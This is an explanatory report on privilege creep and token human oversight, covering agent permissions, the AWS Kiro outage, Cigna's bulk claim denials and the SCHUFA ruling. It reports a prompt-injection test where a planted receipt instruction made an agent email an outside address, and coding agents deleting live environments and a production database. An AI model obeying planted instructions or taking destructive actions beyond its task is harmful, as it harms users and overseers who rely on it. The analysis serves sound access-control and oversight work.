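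Android sorts app permissions into groups, and once a user has approved one permission in a group, an update can add others from that group without asking. For example, an app that reads text messages to find login codes could gain the ability to send messages. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) compared successive versions of 2.2 million apps and found that 17% had added permissions this way. Tests on phones confirmed that Android 16 still approves these additions without a prompt.

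Google grouped permissions to spare users repeated prompts. This reduces approval fatigue but increases privilege creep, much as saved allow rules do for users of coding agents. An added permission is harder to remove than to add, because the settings offer one switch for the whole group. A user who wants to remove an app's access to her videos must also remove its access to her photos.

Akanji and colleagues tried telling the user about each addition. Over 96 days, on one phone with 214 apps, their software found 23 silent additions by 13 apps. That would mean about one notification every four days, few enough that a user might read them.

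### Expiry dates and access reviews

Organisations can remove unneeded access by setting expiry dates or by holding access reviews, in which a manager periodically goes through a list of permissions and decides which to keep. An expiry date ends a permission even if everyone has forgotten about it, whereas a manager who approves the list without reading it leaves every permission in place.

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 12 jobs for an agent, each with four to seven steps, under four policies. To measure surplus access, it counted the permissions that the agent held during each step but did not need for that step, then added up the counts for each job.

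| Policy | Surplus access | Part left over after its last use | Permissions still held at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grant everything at the start | 117.3 | 13 | 22.3 |
| Grant what the job needs at the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Grant each permission when first needed | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Grant each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Careful granting greatly reduced the surplus but did not reduce leftover permissions. An agent that asks for each permission only when it needs it still holds all of them when the job ends. In a small live test, a delivery receipt contained a planted instruction to send a second email to an outside address. The agent sent that email in all nine runs where permissions did not expire and in none of the three where they did. It completed its own task in every run.

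The zeros in the bottom row follow from the design, because the simulation specified exactly which permission each step required. A real system has to predict these permissions, and a wrong prediction either leaves unneeded access or interrupts the work.

Expiry also works only if the permission itself expires. Many systems issue tokens that last an hour, then replace them automatically for as long as the agent keeps its role. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the agent can keep the same unneeded permissions for years. The temporary roles that Microsoft recommends avoid this because the role itself expires.

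People can also renew permissions without thinking. In the earlier example, an agent gets four permissions a month. If each one expires after three months and nobody renews any, the total levels off at 12. If people renew 70% at each expiry, it levels off at 40, the same as with 10% withdrawn each month. If they renew 90%, it levels off at 120. An expiry date with a "renew all" button may therefore achieve very little.

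Reviews have the same weakness. If a manager goes through the list every three months and removes 5% of it, the agent has about 42 permissions after a year, compared with 48 if nobody had reviewed anything. Such bulk approval seems likely because most items on the list will look harmless, the manager may not know what they do, and removing the wrong one will bring a complaint. People approved dangerous commands and overlooked rare targets under much the same conditions. But Microsoft, Oso and the academic studies of permissions counted the access that accounts held, not what reviewers did with access lists, so they offer no direct evidence of bulk approval. An organisation could test for it by adding a few obviously obsolete permissions to a list and seeing whether the manager removes them.

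Okta's *How to implement least privilege for AI agents* favours short-lived access over periodic manual reviews. Okta, which sells identity software, concedes that companies may have to rebuild parts of their systems first and will still need a way to cut off access before it expires. Unlike expiry dates, reviews can also catch permissions that each look reasonable but are dangerous in combination. Microsoft recommends using tools that examine an agent's combined access, and giving each agent a named owner who can explain what its permissions are for.

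Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent itself an incentive to return permissions. It would start with a small set and pay by the minute for any others from a limited budget. In their example, permission to read costs 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as handling untrusted material, seeing sensitive data and being able to send information out. The price is multiplied by 1.5 when the agent has one of these three abilities and by 3 when it has two. The system refuses to grant the third.

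The idea is attractive as a remedy for approval fatigue because an agent can compare prices at every step without getting tired. However, Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested it, and they note that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget. A separate system would therefore enforce the limits and revoke permissions when they expired.

### How far "rarely withdrawn" has been measured

The studies show that many accounts hold far more access than they use, but they provide much less evidence of how the accounts got that access. A developer who writes a wildcard on the first day creates hundreds of surplus permissions at once rather than gradually. One application in Yeboah-Duako and Datta's sample gave the same six permissions to each of five small programs, although each needed only one.

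There is less direct evidence about whether organisations withdraw access that is no longer needed. Microsoft's 2021 report found that over 85% of organisations using its Azure cloud had overly powerful accounts left behind by finished projects. TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* describes a survey of 1,000 technology and security chiefs by CloudEagle.ai, another vendor, in which 48% said former staff still had access, in some cases months after leaving. Many organisations therefore fail to withdraw some access, but neither finding measures how often, because a company that missed one account in 10,000 would count the same as one that missed half of them.

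However, Microsoft reported that the share of programs' accounts that had been inactive for 90 days fell from 80% in 2022 to 40% in 2023, and it credited its own permission-management product. Customers may have deleted many dormant accounts, which would show that organisations can withdraw unused access quickly once they have the tools and someone to do it. The mix of customers or accounts may also have changed.

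For phones, Akanji and colleagues measured additions over time, and Google counted resets over two weeks, but no study combines the two into a net rate. For AI agents, the low value of *w* in the formula remains an assumption, though a reasonable one given who gets blamed when a removal goes wrong. Organisations could test it by recording the date of every grant and withdrawal, or by checking whether older accounts have more unused permissions than new ones with the same job. If older accounts don't have more, most of the unused permissions were there from the start, and granting fewer permissions at the outset would help more than setting expiry dates.

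## The AWS outage involving the coding agent Kiro

In mid-December 2025, a tool that AWS customers use to track their cloud spending stopped working after an AWS engineer used Kiro, a coding agent Amazon had launched that July. The engineer was using a role with broader permissions than the company expected. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026 and traced it to Kiro, while Amazon blamed the role's permissions.

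### What each side says happened

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, software and settings that a system runs on. Rebuilding an environment is an ordinary way to fix a test system, but customers of a live system can't use it during the rebuild.

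Amazon quickly published a rebuttal. The two accounts differ on three points:

| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate an environment | A misconfigured role, which could cause the same problem with any tool or by hand |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption to a customer-facing system | A "brief" interruption to one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
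| Second outage | Another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer, played a part in one | No second event affected AWS |

Amazon confirms the outage and an AI tool's involvement, but calls that involvement a coincidence. The deletion and the 13-hour duration come only from the newspaper's anonymous sources. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't mention the deletion or give a duration. It says no customer contacted the company about the interruption, which is plausible for a spending tool in one region. GeekWire reports that the region was in mainland China.

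Amazon wrote an internal report on the outage but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. Both sides may also have had motives for their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to customers, and some employees may have resented the pressure to use it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had set a goal for 80% of developers to use the tool every week.

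Amazon disputes where the second event happened but doesn't deny that something happened. It called the claim that the event affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

### How Kiro could delete a live system

In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon didn't list the extra permissions, but if the newspaper's sources are right, the role allowed its user to delete a live environment.

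Kiro apparently had no separate role. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Someone had set up the engineer's role with permissions that were too broad, so Kiro had them too when the engineer gave it a task. Kiro could therefore take down Cost Explorer without anyone having to decide that it should be able to.

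A permission prompt could still have stopped the deletion. Amazon stresses that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do without asking. So the engineer either approved the deletion or had already configured Kiro not to ask, but neither side has said which. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that Kiro did not ask, but could also describe an engineer who approved each step without reading it.

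Amazon's own figures give reason to doubt that asking by default offers much protection. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) analysed a week of interactive sessions with Kiro's command-line version. Kiro asked permission before 15.8% of its actions, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched off approvals from the start. The approval rate is as ambiguous as the one for Claude Code, but Giri and Raina say that "permission fatigue" created a risk of missing unsafe actions. They published these figures eleven months after the outage, so they can't show what this engineer did.

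The remaining check was a second person's approval. Engineers would normally have needed it for changes like these, but the Financial Times reported that those involved did not need it here. The public accounts don't explain why. Perhaps approval was part of AWS's process for releasing changes, and the role let its holder bypass that process by changing the live system directly. Or perhaps approval was a custom that only some teams enforced. AWS made peer review mandatory for production access (access to live systems) only after the outage, which implies that there had been at least one way to get that access without review.

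The outage doesn't establish privilege creep, because Amazon hasn't said how long the role had been too broad or how it got that way. An administrator may have added permissions over several years or chosen the wrong template on the first day. The case does show that an agent can have excess permissions as soon as it starts work, because it inherits them from a person.

### An access problem and an AI problem

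On the newspaper's account, Cost Explorer would have kept running if the role had not allowed the deletion, if the agent had not attempted it, or if someone had been there to stop it. That would make the outage both an access control issue and an AI autonomy issue, whereas Amazon called it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue."

Amazon is right that the role was too broad. With narrower permissions, the deletion would have failed whether Kiro or the engineer had attempted it. A person with the same role could also have caused the same outage, but an engineer who knew that customers depended on the system might have looked for a less destructive repair and avoided it despite the broad permissions.

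Another engineer's accident shows how the two causes can combine. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the software misidentified which systems were real. It destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course material, when it was supposed to remove duplicates. He recovered the data with help from AWS support. The setup mistake was his, but he also wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". He had let it both plan and carry out the changes, which he said removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

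Judging whether Kiro's involvement was a coincidence requires comparing failure rates with and without AI tools. If AI tools help with 60% of changes to live systems, they should be involved in about 60% of outages even if changes made with them fail no more often than other changes. A company that wants most of its developers to use an AI tool every week should therefore expect such tools to be involved in outages fairly often. One outage is very weak evidence either that agents are more dangerous than people or that they are as safe. Amazon said it had seen no sign that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it didn't publish the number of failures per change with and without them, which is needed to support that claim.

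### Preventing the next one

If the role was the problem, the remedy is to give agents less access than their operators. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an Amazon team that already does this. Its agent investigates alarms in the systems behind Kiro with read-only access to AWS accounts, and an engineer decides what to do about its findings. An agent with that access couldn't have deleted an environment. The restriction hardly limits this team's agent, because 96.9% of its actions only read information. It would be much more limiting for an agent whose job is to make repairs.

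Giving agents their own identities makes it easier to narrow their access. AWS previewed a feature that does this in December 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026). Programs that used to share one role can each get their own credentials, which last from 15 minutes to 12 hours depending on the credential type and settings. Expiring credentials would do little to stop a deletion that takes minutes, so the new identity also needs narrower permissions.

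The feature has built-in support for agents that run on certain AWS platforms. An agent on an engineer's laptop is harder to tell apart from the engineer, since both may use the same login. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) proposes that the login service record whether a person or an agent is acting, and in which session. AWS's activity log could then show who or what deleted something. The method relies on the labels that coding agents attach to the commands they run, which Steele considers reasonable because agents generally don't try to hide. The method would have made the argument over Kiro easier to resolve, though it wouldn't by itself have prevented the outage.

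If the agent's choice was the problem, the remedy is to restrict what it does with the access it has. AWS Greenlight, a service AWS announced on 1 December 2026, is one attempt to do this. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that customers set limits on an agent's behaviour and the service turns them into enforced rules. The service also uses mathematical logic to check that the agent can't break those rules. A rule against deleting live environments could then apply even to an agent with an overly broad role.

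Somebody still has to write that rule, and the software has to identify live environments correctly. Grigorev's setup mistake involved the second requirement, and proving that an agent obeys a rule doesn't correct a wrong label. Narrow permissions fail in a similar way if an administrator assigns the wrong role. It is worth using both remedies because the same mistake is unlikely to defeat both.

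### Tighter access after the outage

AWS responded with what it calls numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access and, according to The Decoder, staff training. Amazon says it added them to learn from the event, not because the damage was large. An organisation can therefore take back authority after a small incident, which counts against any claim that access only ever grows.

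It is less clear how much authority AWS took back. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. It also depends on what the peer reviews. A colleague who approves each change would see a proposed deletion before it happened. But if the colleague only approves the engineer's request to enter the live system, an agent could enter with the engineer and delete the environment without further review.

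Reviewers also need time to read the changes. In his newsletter Last Week in AWS, Corey Quinn objected that peer review depends on the people Amazon had been laying off by the thousands. He also accused the company of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool. Layoffs don't prove that reviewers are overloaded, but a second approval adds little if the second person doesn't read the change either.

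Amazon has reduced how often Kiro asks users for approval. The "Approve for me" feature, which Giri and Raina announced in November 2026 and which is off by default, has an AI model review actions that the user's rules don't cover. In a week of internal use, the model reviewed about 30% of actions and passed about 2% of those to a person, or about six in every 1,000 actions overall. Giri and Raina note that the feature doesn't limit what a command can reach once it runs, so the breadth of the role's permissions matters as much as before.

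### The dispute over Amazon's retail site

In March 2026 Amazon and the Financial Times clashed again, this time over failures of Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four severe incidents in one week. The newspaper had seen two versions of an internal document. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, but the reference was removed before the meeting that discussed them.

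Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If that is right, changing the tool's permissions would not have helped, because the engineer was the one who acted on the advice. The tool had real authority over the decision without having permission to carry it out. Amazon again blamed a person's mistake and systems that let the mistake spread too far.

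Amazon and the newspaper also disagree about whether the company changed its approval rules. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes this as a new requirement. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), for *‘Proceed with caution’*, that it had no such requirement, and said in its own post that reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools were false.

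However, internal documents described by Business Insider show Amazon tightening approvals more generally. According to NDTV's summary of that report, the company began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, document it in an approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces Amazon's reliability rules.

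This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the reset covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI had helped to write it. The reported senior sign-off is harder to reconcile with the denial. Amazon may have planned it and then dropped it, since the newspaper's evidence was an email about what an upcoming meeting would put in place.

The documents also suggest why a general rule made sense. They link Amazon's AI assistant Q to an incident on 2 March in which the company lost 120,000 orders. It lost 6.3 million in an outage on 5 March, which followed a change that someone had released without the formal documentation and approval process. A rule that applied only to AI-assisted work might not have covered that change.

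Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, called the new practices temporary and also promised more durable safeguards. Unlike standing access, these restrictions would expire after 90 days unless someone extended them.

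## Insurance denials signed in bulk at Cigna

Amazon responded to its outages by requiring more people to approve changes. Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, already required a doctor's signature before refusing to pay a claim on medical grounds. In March 2023, the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were signing these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

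### How PxDx worked

A US doctor who bills an insurer sends one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. For certain tests and treatments, Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses it accepts as justification. Its PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the codes on each claim with that list. Cigna automatically pays the claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the company and can deny payment on the grounds that the treatment was not "medically necessary".

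Normally a nurse would screen such a claim before a medical director reviewed it. Former employees told ProPublica that with PxDx, directors saw no patient records and signed denials electronically in groups. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took about ten seconds.

According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One director, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 in January and February. At 1.2 seconds each, that would have taken her about 40 hours.

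One of the denial letters she signed was for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill.

PxDx was a rule-based system that looked up codes in a list people had written, and it learned nothing from data. Cigna describes it as "simple sorting technology" that involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence, and in its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm by the usual definition, but PxDx is certainly not AI in the modern sense. It still shows how a required signature can stop reflecting a decision by the person signing. The list determined the outcome because the doctors had neither the information nor the time to reach a different one, and a much more capable system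 would have had the same authority over them.

### Testing Cigna's account

Cigna says it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after patients had received them, so nobody went without care because of it. Cigna automatically paid 94% of the claims that went through the system. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side set out its case, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and say medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

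The 94% figure is compatible with ProPublica's count. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx processed about five million claims in those two months and Cigna paid 4.7 million of them without delay, which benefited the doctors who sent the bills. But the 94% doesn't measure how carefully anyone reviewed the 300,000 denied claims.

Even without the 1.2-second figure, the number of denials left little time for review. If Dopke had worked only on PxDx claims for eight hours a day over 40 working days, she would still have had less than ten seconds for each. This assumes the spreadsheet behind the count is right. Former Cigna doctors said it showed total denials, and Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about it.

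Cigna also points out that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code, and that Cigna will then pay it automatically. This makes mistakes easier to fix, but it also suggests that the diagnosis code determined the original denial, since a new code can reverse it without any medical director changing their mind.

A better defence is that the claims often needed no deliberation. Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes as reasons for a vitamin D test, and if a claim has none of them, a doctor may quickly see that the policy doesn't cover it. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, said it let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. If he is right, most of the denials may have been correct. But then the doctor's signature added nothing to the list, although it implied to patients that a doctor had judged their case.

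### Why signing was cheaper than checking

Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the bills. Cigna had therefore been paying many small claims without looking at them, but bulk signing made it worthwhile to deny them.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test that checks for nerve damage. Officials estimated in a company presentation that year that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If reviewing each claim properly had cost $200, the denials would have lost Cigna more than $1 million a year, so the plan only made financial sense if doctors spent almost no time on each claim. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that the denials would create "a negative customer experience" and might raise patients'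 own costs, but it still added the test.

Cigna says it doesn't profit from denials, because the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs. It also says its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. But it sent them a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Although the scorecard rewarded speed rather than denial, signing a denial was the fastest way to clear a PxDx claim, because a director who disagreed had to find the file and read it while the other claims waited.

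Careful doctors could also get into trouble. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who kept finding errors in files that Cigna's nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She said her bosses put her on a performance improvement plan and warned her in 2020 that she might lose her job if she didn't work faster. This is one doctor's account, and nurses had already worked on her cases, which they didn't do for PxDx claims, but it suggests that directors who slowed down risked being disciplined.

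Patients could have corrected bad denials by appealing, but Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial. On PBS News Hour, Rogin reported that US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Many people will pay a bill of a few hundred dollars rather than spend months disputing it.

Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that around 80% of the denials that Cigna's customers appealed were overturned. If that rate and the estimated 5% appeal rate both held for the 300,000 denials, patients would have appealed 15,000 and won 12,000, leaving 96% of the denials in place. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 80% of the other denials were also wrong. But with so few appeals, Cigna would have learned very little about its mistakes from them.

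Van Terheyden did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled in his favour and Cigna paid. So a closer review can still reach a poor decision, at least when the reviewer works for the same company.

### Tired reviewers and reviewers with no time

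A tired reviewer and a reviewer whose employer allows no time for review can produce nearly identical records, with very short review times and almost no disagreement. The experiments on permission prompts described earlier found several psychological reasons why people stop paying attention, but none is needed to explain PxDx, because even a rested and conscientious doctor couldn't review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds.

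More detailed records could tell the two apart:

| | Tired reviewer | Process that leaves no time |
|---|---|---|
| First cases of the day | Slower and more careful than later ones | As quick as the last |
| Information on the screen | Enough to judge the case | Too little to judge the case |
| Disagreement | Falls as the work goes on | Rare from the start |
| Useful remedies | Breaks, shorter queues, rotation | More reviewers, access to the file, an end to batch signing |

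Measures to reduce fatigue would have made almost no difference at Cigna. Halving every doctor's queue without changing their hours would have given each claim 2.4 seconds instead of 1.2. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours over the two months, compared with about 100 at the reported speed. That is the full working time of nearly 80 doctors. Muney acknowledged that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he considered inefficient.

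He has a point about the cost, since few people would want an insurer to spend $200 deciding whether to pay $135. But Cigna could have kept paying the small claims, or denied them automatically and told patients that no doctor had reviewed them. ProPublica reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims but do not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds. Private insurers often can't openly deny claims automatically, because many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses payment for medical reasons.

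### The lawsuit and California's rules

Some Cigna executives had wondered whether such fast denials were legal. A former official who helped conceive the programme said they thought it might be in a "legal gray zone", but that the legal department approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator later told ProPublica that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it hard to comply with state law.

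Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the system. Drozd held that the plain language of the plans does not allow an algorithm to make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", so the patients could pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits.

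He also allowed a claim under a California law that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that if doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on each request, they couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

At this stage Judge Drozd had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about how Cigna's doctors worked. He dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He also ruled that three of the six patients couldn't challenge the use of PxDx, because he accepted Cigna's evidence that it hadn't handled their claims.

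Another patient left the case in August 2026, according to the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), so two named plaintiffs remain. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by then. Under its proposed schedule, the patients would ask the court in October 2026 to let them represent everyone in the same position, and the two sides would argue over that request into 2027. The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

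California's SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025, forbids AI systems, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed clinician must make the decision and must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Because the law covers any "software tool", an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system isn't an algorithm. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, so a regulator would still have to show that a clinician who signed a decision hadn't really considered the case. European courts have faced a similar question about credit scores.

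Newer disputes involve systems closer to modern AI and more serious consequences for patients. Georgetown Law's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* summarises a suit alleging that UnitedHealth relied on AI tools to deny claims under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. The estates of patients who lost coverage for care after a hospital stay brought the suit. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, reports that the case has survived a major challenge and forced the company to turn over internal information about its nH Predict algorithm. Albarazi (2026), in *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026*, also lists a case against the insurer Humana.

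There appear to be no public figures on whether Cigna's doctors now spend longer on PxDx claims or deny fewer of them. Cigna (2026) says it has cut prior authorisations by about 15%, but patients need those approvals before treatment, while PxDx reviews claims afterwards.

### Who gained authority

PxDx had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, because its output settled almost every claim it flagged. But it had no discretion. Managers chose which procedures went on the list and had the doctors sign denials in batches. When they added the nerve test, they knew roughly how many more claims Cigna would deny and how much money it would save. Most of the control that the doctors lost over individual claims went to the managers.

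The process still involved some medical judgment. Cigna says its coverage policies draw on peer-reviewed research, so doctors may well have shaped the rules. But the rule on vitamin D tests was general, so only someone who read van Terheyden's file could take account of what his doctor had noticed about him.

The managers also set up the system deliberately, with their lawyers' approval, so it did not gain its authority by accident. Its reach may have grown more gradually. Officials could weigh the costs and savings of each new procedure separately, as they did with the nerve test, while every addition gave the same doctors more to sign.

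Doctors remained responsible for denials they no longer controlled. Van Terheyden's letter carried Dopke's signature but did not identify who had decided which diagnoses would justify his test. Investigators could at least find the line on the list that led to his denial and ask who had put it there. A model that learns from past cases may have no such line. Managers may not know why it recommended ending payment for a particular patient, but they would still have decided how many cases each doctor had to sign in an hour.

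## The SCHUFA ruling and the legal test for a human decision

European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so courts have had to ask when a person has really taken part. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that such a score can itself be a decision, even if a bank formally grants or refuses the loan.

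### The refused loan

A lender turned down a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information to its partners, who made the decisions.

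In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

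SCHUFA's argument would have left Article 22 with little effect on credit scores, because the agency used automated processing without making the decision, and the bank that made the decision could involve an employee. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) describes this older reading, under which systems that supplement human judgment appear to fall outside the prohibition. It calls the rule that preceded Article 22 a "dead letter" and suggests that Article 22 could become one too.

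### Why the Court treated the score as a decision

Article 22 applies only if a decision was made by automated processing alone and significantly affects someone. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. SCHUFA plainly calculated its scores automatically. To establish that the scores significantly affect people, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases".

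The CJEU concluded that calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. That phrase came from the Wiesbaden court's question. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the CJEU also took its description of the banks' behaviour from that court, and never said how strongly a third party must rely on the score. Elsewhere the judgment refers to a score that plays a "determining role", which sounds like a stricter test. A bank that gave the score half the weight in its decisions would draw on it strongly, but the score wouldn't always determine the result.

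The Court also worried about a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ couldn't have demanded this information from SCHUFA, and the bank generally wouldn't have had it.

Under the ruling, the decision belongs to the party with real authority, even if another party has formal authority. Whether SCHUFA's calculation counts as a decision therefore depends on what banks do with the score. If bank employees gradually stop making exceptions, the same calculation becomes a decision, even though SCHUFA has changed nothing and may not know that the banks have.

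The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German statute validly authorised SCHUFA's scores, which that court seriously doubted, so the ruling didn't ban credit scoring. The CJEU also tied its argument about the gap to cases with three parties. That argument would carry less weight for a bank that builds its own scoring model, because the bank can't blame a separate agency for withholding the explanation. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023), Hamburg's data protection commissioner still saw wider consequences and compared credit agencies with AI systems that prepare decisions for people.

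In February 2025 the CJEU strengthened the right to information in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach its result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

### Following the score 990 times in 1,000

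Suppose a bank employee handles 1,000 loan applications, each with a score and a file, and follows the score in 990 of them. What mattered in OQ's case was the treatment of low scores, which this figure doesn't show. If 900 of the scores are high and 100 are low, and her ten exceptions are all loans granted despite a low score, then 90% of low scores lead to refusal. The share rises to 100% if the exceptions are all refusals despite a high score. The Court set no threshold, so it is unclear whether 90% counts as "almost all".

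Her agreement may also be justified. If the score is wrong for ten of the 1,000 applicants, a perfect reviewer would follow it 990 times. An employee who reversed ten decisions at random would also follow it 990 times, but she would correct only 0.1 mistakes on average.

The most useful evidence comes from cases where the file and the score conflict. The bank could plant applications with scores based on somebody else's debts and see whether the employee notices. It could also give several employees the same files with different scores. Some difference in their decisions would be reasonable, because a score can contain information that the file lacks. But if they refuse even applicants with excellent files whenever the score is low, the score is determining the outcome.

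Rechecking a random sample of her decisions would reveal less. If five of the 990 agreements were wrong, a second reviewer who rechecked 300 of them at random and made no mistakes would still find none of the five about one time in six.

Her working conditions also matter, including how long she has for each file and whether disagreeing with the score counts against her. She also needs enough information to disagree. If SCHUFA keeps its factors and weights secret, she can still take account of an applicant's new job, but she can't tell whether SCHUFA has given an old debt too much weight.

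Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a decision. A regulator that can demand records and run tests has a better chance than this suggests, but a rejected applicant can do neither.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The main rule, in force since 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

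The new wording makes it harder to present a token signature as a human decision, but the Act also relaxes the rules on automated decisions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by automated means if they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

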